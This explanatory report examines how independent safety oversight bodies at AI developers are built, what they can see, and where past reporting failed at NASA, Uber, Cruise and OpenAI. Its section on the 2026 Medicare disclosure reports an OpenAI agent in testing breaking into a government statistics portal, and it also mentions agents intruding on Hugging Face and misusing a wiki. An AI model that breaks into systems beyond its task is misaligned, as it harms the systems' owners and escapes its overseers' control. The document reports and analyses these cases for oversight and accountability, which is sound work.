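# Independent safety oversight bodies at AI developers and what they can see of actual practice

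## What is an independent safety oversight body?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents describing how they intend to keep those systems safe. An independent safety oversight body is a person or group that reviews this safety work and does not answer to the operational management that runs it. Operational management means the executives and team leads who decide what the company trains, deploys and releases, and when.

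An independent safety oversight body can examine both formal policy and actual practice. Formal policy consists of written rules and commitments, such as a safety framework that names the tests a model must pass before release. Actual practice is what staff and systems do from day to day, including exceptions, shortcuts and near misses. Anyone can judge a published policy by reading it, but to find out whether staff follow it, a reviewer needs access to records, systems and people inside the company. Operational management usually controls that access.

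The word "oversight" covers very different arrangements. An in-house safety team, an internal audit department, a board committee, an outside assessor and a government regulator may all examine the same AI model, but the people under review have more power over some of these bodies than others. Corporate auditors have a standard scheme for telling these roles apart.

### The three lines model

The scheme is the three lines model, originally called "three lines of defense". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says its popularity soared after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which failures of risk management had helped to cause. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), a revised text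 replaced the older position paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure.

The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, who advise the product teams and challenge them. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that examines everyone else's risk management and reports to the board of directors. Some writers on banking count outside auditors and government supervisors as a fourth line.

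Jonas Schuett, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described which teams at an AI developer would belong to each line. He puts research leads and product managers in the first line, where an executive such as the chief technology officer has final responsibility. The second line consists of a risk management team and the legal and compliance team. An outsider would expect the technical safety, ethics and policy teams to be in the second line too, but Schuett hesitates to put them there. He writes that their members rarely see risk management as their job, and that companies should arguably avoid giving it to them. A developer can therefore employ many safety researchers and still have nobody assigned to check whether product teams follow the rules.

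A safety team that takes on the checking is still part of management. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". Even if the team is excellent and its head talks to the board every month, it shares in the decisions it would have to criticise.

A board committee has great formal power, since a board can replace the chief executive, but its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett argues for internal audit partly because it gives these directors an ally inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is one such committee, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts less directly, by appointing some of that company's directors.

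When Schuett surveyed public information in 2022, mid-sized laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not appear to have internal audit teams. The large technology companies had them, but those teams often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) made the full case for such a team, but conceded that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its auditors' ability to spot ineffective practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether to employ them or bring them in from outside, and how often they should audit.

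Outside assessors are more detached from the developer but usually know less about its work. Companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and an external audit typically covers a single point in time. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working for a period on a developer's premises and systems, are one attempt to reduce these problems. Unlike the others, a regulator gets its authority from law. Where legislation provides for it, a regulator has compelled access, meaning access that a law or court can enforce.

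In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better, though some of it is slight. For example, one German survey of 37 chief audit executives found only that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics also point out that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The model is useful for describing roles, but the presence of all three lines on an organisation chart is little evidence that they work.

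### Five tests of independence

Five questions divide independence into parts that an outsider can check. The first four are based on the IIA's account of internal audit. In that account, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and provides the resources for it. The chief auditor reports primarily to the board, and the auditors have "unfettered access" to people, resources and data. The fifth question matters once the public, as well as the board, relies on the findings.

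1. Who appoints and removes the members? A reviewer whom the chief executive can dismiss has a reason to soften bad news.
2. Who pays them? After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its individual centres went on drawing their money from the very activities they oversaw, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, recounts.
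3. To whom do they report? If findings go first to the manager whose work they concern, that manager can bury them, or negotiate over them.
4. Who decides what they see? This covers documents, raw data, systems and private conversations with staff. It also covers timing, since a reviewer who learns of a decision after the release can no longer affect it.
5. Who decides what they publish? A company may have good reasons for redaction, the removal of information before publication, such as protecting security details. The same power can remove embarrassment.

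The usual answers for each kind of body look roughly like this, though particular bodies depart from them.

| Body | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Who or what decides what it sees | Who or what decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | Management | The company | Management | Management | Management |
| Internal audit | The board | The company, on a plan the board approves | The board | The auditors, if the board backs them | The board; findings normally stay inside |
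| Board committee | The board or the owners | The company | The full board | In practice, largely the executives | The company |
| Outside assessor | The company, by contract | Often the company | The company, sometimes the public | The contract | The contract |
| Regulator | The government | Taxpayers or industry fees | The government, sometimes the courts | Legislation | Legislation |

Few oversight bodies clearly pass or clearly fail a test of independence. Internal auditors, for example, are paid by the company they audit, and their profession does not regard that as disqualifying. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) repeats the profession's view that independence does not mean complete isolation. However, the profession expects auditors to decline to give assurance about any activity they run or recently ran.

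### How an independent body can still be wrong

In a fictional example, staff at an AI developer use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on the company's systems with little supervision. The company's published policy requires monitoring of every internal agent session. A charitable foundation appoints the members of the company's safety panel and pays them from an endowment. The panel reports to the board and can publish whatever it likes. It meets four of the five tests as fully as anyone could reasonably ask.

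However, the panel relies on a quarterly briefing from the company's safety team for its information. The latest briefing puts monitoring coverage at 100%, but that figure comes from a dashboard that counts only the sessions routed to the monitor. Some months earlier, an engineer had exempted a tool that agents use to compile and test code, because the monitor slowed it down and a deadline was close. That tool handles 1,200 of the 10,000 sessions in a week, so true coverage is 88%, as anyone who opened the raw logs could work out. The panel therefore publishes a false report, even though nobody has lied to it or interfered with its work.

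Something similar happened at NASA. Vaughan served on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and compared the two accidents. She writes that NASA's external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and that safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. The agency's internal safety organisation was in a weaker position because it depended on NASA for authority and money, lost staff to budget cuts, and could not run its own tests, which might have challenged the engineers' assessments.

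Vaughan calls this mechanism structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew about the faults that destroyed the two shuttles, but the overseers had no way to learn how serious they were, because the only analysis came up the hierarchy from the project groups that had already judged the faults safe to fly with. NASA's four-tier review before each launch was adversarial by design and open to all, but it endorsed those judgments for the same reason.

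### Why policy and practice come apart

The engineer in the invented case did something quite ordinary. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, the safety researcher Hollnagel (2017) separates work-as-imagined, which is what people assume about how they or others should work, from work-as-done, which is how people actually work, in one case or routinely. The people who write plans and procedures are typically away from the place of work and lack up-to-date knowledge of it. Whoever wrote "every session" may never have heard of the code-testing tool. Hollnagel also holds that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because every prescription assumes working conditions that will change.

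Hollnagel therefore treats the gap as information about what the work demands, not simply as the workers' fault. His diagram places auditors and accident investigators among those who imagine work, alongside designers and planners, and he recommends that they leave their desks and go where the work happens. This is a good argument for access, but it gives a reviewer less help in deciding which adaptations are dangerous. Hollnagel wants variation kept "within acceptable limits", and someone still has to decide what those limits are for a safety monitor.

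Limits can also move, which is Vaughan's subject. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, advised against flying below 53°F because cold might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan began studying the case as an example of misconduct. Thirteen months in, she found that actions the presidential commission had classed as rule violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She rejected her hypothesis and concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct.

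Her alternative is the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly reclassify a departure from expected performance as an acceptable risk. Shuttles had returned with eroded O-rings for years. Often the flight after a damaged one had less damage or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other anomalies looked too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so frequent that it seemed a sign of the machine behaving as predicted, and each safe return strengthened that belief. Vaughan's account contradicts that of the commission, which blamed flawed decisions by managers. The Columbia investigators reached an organisational explanation like hers, but she was on their staff, so this is not fully independent support.

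In the invented company, a week without a reported incident is poor evidence that the exemption is safe, because the missing monitor is what would have detected an incident. Yet each such week makes the exemption look safer. If a manager then signs a formal waiver, the exemption complies with the rules. A reviewer who checks only for compliance would approve it, and would have approved much of what NASA did as well. Someone also has to check whether the standard itself has slipped.

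Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer another explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Because the rules get in the way of efficiency, organisations respond by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for show while letting daily activity follow practical needs. Inspection threatens this arrangement, so organisations minimise it or turn it into ceremony. Outsiders often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, and Meyer and Rowan include accrediting agencies and boards of trustees among them.

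They expect decoupling especially where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and their examples include research and development units. On this view, the words "every session" serve to reassure customers and officials, whatever happens in the code-testing tool. A company might found a safety panel for the same reason, because a serious company is supposed to have one. But the paper offers a theory for others to test, illustrated largely with examples from schools, hospitals and public agencies, so it cannot establish that any particular policy is ceremonial. They also take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, since an atmosphere of good faith may bind people to do their best.

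### What policy documents leave out

A policy sets out in advance, and in general terms, what staff will do. It has no natural place for what happened afterwards, and policy documents typically omit four kinds of event:

- Exceptions. These include waivers, exemptions and "temporary" workarounds, together with who approved them and when they expire. The exempted tool in the invented case is one.
- Missed checks. A policy contains the requirement to run a test before release. How often staff ran the test late, cut it short or skipped it is a separate fact.
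- Near misses, in which something went wrong and luck or a late catch prevented the harm. O-ring erosion on shuttles that landed safely amounted to years of near misses, which NASA recorded and came to read as reassurance.
- Overruled objections. On the night before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in a teleconference, and managers went ahead. No safety policy could have told an outsider about that argument. It became public because a presidential commission, with the power to obtain documents and require testimony, investigated the accident.

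## Which reporting failures led to calls for independent review?

The case for independent review of AI developers rests largely on incidents in which people inside a company knew about a problem but someone who needed to know did not. The best-documented incidents involve self-driving cars, because investigators can demand documents after a crash on a public road. The evidence about OpenAI's board is weaker because much of it comes from former directors who dismissed the chief executive and lost the struggle that followed, and most of the rest comes from the company.

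### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was driving itself when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

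The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the vehicle operator's distraction as the probable cause. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also lists ineffective oversight of operators by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) among the contributing factors.

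ATG had a rule against using a phone at the wheel, and its test cars had cameras pointing at the operator. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings. ATG could not document how often it made spot checks, and it acknowledged that it usually made them after a report of a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Regular checks would probably have caught more.

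The operator in the crash had a good employment record. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, received no reprimands, and earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that ATG had looked at any of her recordings before the crash. On the fatal trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone.

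Until autumn 2017, ATG also had a second employee in the passenger seat, who took notes on the car's behaviour and was the person most likely to notice a problem. ATG then stopped sending a second employee and gave the note-taking to the driver. This let it run more cars but, in the NTSB's view, removed a layer of safety. ATG had no dedicated safety manager to question the change, and the head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, did that job as well as his own.

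Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, warned executives in an 890-word email. Efrati made the warning public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. According to Gizmodo, Miller wrote to the head of the unit, its vice-president of software, and five lawyers and executives just before leaving for another job. He complained that the backup drivers had too little training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also said the cars hit something every 15,000 miles, drivers had to take control every one to three miles, and ATG had been slow to investigate several accidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. Fortune (2018) notes that The Information, the outlet that published the email, verified his claims with current and former employees. MyJoyOnline reported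 Uber's reply that it had every confidence in the team's work.

The NTSB's findings support Miller's complaint about supervision more clearly than his complaint about crashes. He wrote that accidents were routine and usually the fault of the operator or the technology. ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. However, those records exclude incidents under manual control, and they depended on staff reporting and investigating incidents properly, which Miller said staff did not always do.

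Arizona's rules would not have revealed any of this. The state did not require companies to apply before testing, and companies that kept a person in the car did not have to confirm in writing that they were following the rules. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but published no evaluation of them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers held permits to test in California. ATG published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

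ATG stopped road tests the day after the woman's death and resumed in December 2018 with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG also moved its operational safety staff into a department independent of the developers and let any employee ask for testing to stop. An outside review commissioned by the company recommended unannounced checks on operators. In its letter to the federal regulator, the NTSB recommended making self-assessments compulsory and setting up a process for evaluating them.

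### Cruise's account of its 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day, but most of them still didn't know about the dragging afterward. GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate why, and the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and messages and interviewed 88 current and former employees (Electrek, 2024).

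Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, so ignorance does not explain the reporting failure. They had been slow to look at the evidence, though. Ziniti (2024) notes in *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* that for hours after the full video became available, none of the 75 employees in the company's crisis Slack channel watched it through.

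At the briefings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, as the company acknowledged when it released the findings. Luu's summary of the report links the omission to the leaders' fixation on correcting press stories that blamed their car for the accident. Staff therefore told officials about the human driver who had hit the woman first, but not about what the robotaxi did afterwards.

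California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise had at first believed the officials had seen the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, Michigan Public (2024) reported. It did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators intentionally. But in a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

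The public could at least read all 195 pages of that report, which Cruise released after an administrative law judge at California's utilities regulator ordered the company to file it (Cruise, 2024). By then Cruise had replaced the managers whom the report criticised.

### OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The board consisted of Sam Altman, the chief executive, his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and several directors who did not work for the company. It had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity and could dismiss Altman.

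OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In a recorded deposition for the case, Toner repeated her account under oath, saying that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Toner was not surprised to find out this way because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Toner had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

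Former director Tasha McCauley also testified about the launch and said that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, another former director and Musk's companion, cited the launch in her testimony as a reason for her concern about Altman's leadership, California Insider reported. It is therefore fairly well established that the outside directors did not know about the launch, although Altman and his two colleagues, who were also directors, did.

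Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, replied for the company in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman highly forthcoming during six months of near-daily contact with the company. The first point is a reasonable defence, because few people expected ChatGPT to become a famous product and chief executives do not normally ask directors to approve a new interface for an existing model.

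That defence does not cover the complaints about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a committee of people from the two companies that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. In the 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which left them unable to judge whether those processes worked.

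Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a similar problem within management. According to AI Directory, she testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Murati was not simply an opponent of Altman's, since Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* records that she supported his return in 2023 because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

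*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, recounts how OpenAI's outside directors learned by chance that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour meeting with the directors. Afterwards, an employee stopped one of the directors in the hallway and told them about it. Microsoft at first publicly denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model but, according to later press accounts, then conceded that they had.

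On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever and Murati had already complained about his management. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The new board oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal.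 When Toner's podcast appeared, Taylor cited these conclusions and regretted that she was reopening the matter.

These accounts contradict each other less than either side's tone suggests. Toner's main complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, and WilmerHale also found a loss of trust. Directors can lose confidence in the information they receive without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The summary leaves open whether their distrust was justified.

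Both sides had a stake in the answer. Musk wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to argue this. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. WilmerHale worked for directors who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Quinn Emanuel also worked for the side it was investigating, but anyone can compare its conclusions with the evidence in its 195-page report, which is not possible with OpenAI's short summary.

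In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that the affair showed self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments must therefore regulate AI companies. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee within days.

### The Medicare disclosure, 2026

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's later review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent did read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file there.

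In November, at a senator's request, a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that show how slowly news of the break-in spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events in Australian time, which puts the break-in on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
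| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
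| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the break-in and at least four more to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff had not gone to ministers because they saw the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He conceded that this was not good enough and apologised.

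Some of the delay happened inside the Australian government. Services Australia initially rated the incident as low impact. The AI Safety Institute, then only a few months old, heard nothing until an adviser in the minister's office asked whether anyone had involved it. Services Australia's chief information security officer told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, found the manner of the notification unacceptable.

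Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. When a government depends on a company to report break-ins and hears nothing, it cannot know whether the company has nothing to report or has not yet looked.

OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information. It also began monitoring models in training in real time, and it told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australia set up a taskforce and began considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would support.

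### Four types of reporting failure

Information about a problem has to pass from the people closest to it to management, then to the board, and sometimes to public authorities. In these cases, reporting failed at four different points.

| Type of failure | Cases | What an independent body would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The news stays in the team | Phone use by Uber's test drivers | The right to pull recordings at random |
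| The news stops at management | Miller's email to Uber's executives | A direct line from staff, and the power to suspend tests |
| The news reaches the board distorted, or not at all | The ChatGPT launch, the skipped review in India, inaccurate accounts of safety processes | Lists of releases and of safety approvals, and private conversations with staff |
| The news reaches authorities late or incomplete | Cruise's briefings, the Medicare portal | The original evidence, and freedom to pass it on |

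All these cases became public through a crash, a lawsuit, a leak or the company's own admission. They provide little evidence of how often reporting fails, and none about the times when an ordinary internal report worked.

Phone use by Uber's drivers would have been the easiest problem to catch. The rule against it was clear, and the recordings existed. On the fatal trip, the driver looked down for a third of the time, which a reviewer with no technical knowledge could have spotted in a few minutes. Nobody knows whether she did the same on earlier trips, but 18 of her colleagues had already broken the rule on camera.

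An outside reviewer can also detect skipped safety reviews by comparing the models in use with the Deployment Safety Board's approvals. This comparison would have revealed the test in India if the list of models included Microsoft's trials as well as OpenAI's own products. It would also expose a release that went ahead because an executive wrongly told a colleague that it needed no approval. It would not have helped with the ChatGPT launch unless OpenAI had a rule that the board of directors must be told of launches in advance. That failure was mainly due to what the directors had asked to be told, and a board can fix it by asking for more.

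A body that received Miller's warning email on the same day as the executives would have had only five days to read and check it and stop the tests. But the problems he described, such as weak training and accidents that ATG had been slow to investigate, had built up over a long time. Regular conversations with test drivers and supervisors during the previous winter might have revealed them well before he wrote it.

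Cruise held its briefings the day after the crash, too soon for a panel that meets monthly or quarterly to review them. A reviewer already inside the company, with the authority to contact regulators, might have corrected the record within a day or two, before the Department of Motor Vehicles acted three weeks after the crash. The officials could also have insisted on a copy of the video, so that a bad connection would not matter.

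An independent body would have been much more likely to discover the Medicare incident from mid-August than in the first eight weeks, when the evidence sat unread in the company's logs. OpenAI found it in a review of what it called billions of runs, and an outside panel could not have searched that much material without the company's tools and computers. By 12 August at the latest, there was a written record of the incident, and anyone with access to the security team's files could have seen it and asked who had told the Australians. The terms of the appointment would have determined whether the reviewer could then tell the Australians without OpenAI's permission.

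OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee whose job included such questions. On 9 September 2026, before Medicare was in the news, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about earlier breaches by its agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) had just reported another incident, in which agents turned a wiki into a message board and OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Better access would not have helped if the committee heard promptly and did not press for disclosure, but if it heard late, it lacked timely information, as did the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

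## How are oversight boards inside AI developers built?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Senator Blumenthal asked about, consists of a few part-time directors. On paper they can stop OpenAI from releasing any model, but they learn about each model largely from the managers who want to release it. The SSC is unusually well documented because two state attorneys general negotiated over its powers in 2025 and published the main terms. Anthropic relies on a trust that elects some of its directors, while the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI leave release decisions to people inside the company.

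### How OpenAI's committee changed in 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it. The other five members were senior employees, namely the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness (the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities), safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI, and most of them ran the teams whose work the committee would judge. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

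This first committee could only advise. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board. The company would then tell the public which ones it had adopted.

One recommendation was to make the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) announced a new membership without Altman, Taylor or the five employees. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his seat.

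The new committee shared oversight of model launches with the full board and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. Company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. It would also have "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, which would let members hear from people other than executives. OpenAI did not say whether members could meet those teams without a manager present, or open the test records themselves.

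OpenAI's board set out the committee's formal powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked the company to publish it.

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which is easy to confuse with the SSC. It is made up of employees from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards, and makes recommendations to leadership. It would belong to the second line in the three lines model.

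Both bodies have a role in major releases. Staff first test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's formal policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the version in force in early 2025, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. Leadership then decides how to act on the group's advice and briefs the SSC on the evaluations. The SSC can delay the launch.

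Other people choose the tests, interpret the results and decide what to put in the briefing before the committee considers a model. If an executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group's objection to a release, someone would have to tell the committee about the disagreement before it could act on it.

### The terms that California and Delaware obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter) called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

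Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in exchange for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the terms in more detail. The list in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is close to it on the points that concern the SSC:

- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models.
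- It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

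California's text adds a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI had to send that contract to the attorney general.

The committee's power to halt a release even when a model meets the thresholds adds to the formal policy. If a model scored "medium" under the 2025 rules, managers could say that it had passed. The committee could still hold it back, for instance because it thought the tests were too easy.

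The chair, Kolter, has a right only to the information that the company's directors receive. If executives leave something out of the directors' papers, as Helen Toner says they did before 2023, this clause gives him no claim to it. Keeping him off the company's board makes him more independent, but Delaware's corporation law lets directors examine a company's books and records for purposes related to their role, and an observer does not get that right by attending meetings.

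Another clause, which may prove more useful, requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research, tools and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for its own analysts and testers, and the company could not refuse simply by disputing the need. However, the clause covers support for the Foundation as a whole and does not mention logs or incident files. The request would also have to go through the Foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's.

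That overlap limits the SSC's independence more than its membership list suggests. Not For Private Gain found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. That count does not include Paul Christiano, who was appointed in September 2026. Altman is on both boards. He left the committee in 2024 but still belongs to the body that gives it its powers. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing those powers, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. However, the agreement also commits OpenAI to preserving the SSC's authority to halt releases. Disputes about the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

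### Can the committee stop training?

The agreement doesn't make clear whether the SSC has authority over training runs. The SSC oversees model development, which would ordinarily include training, and a decision to resume a dangerous training run sounds like an action relating to safety. But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, and suggests that the company publish the relevant wording of the contract.

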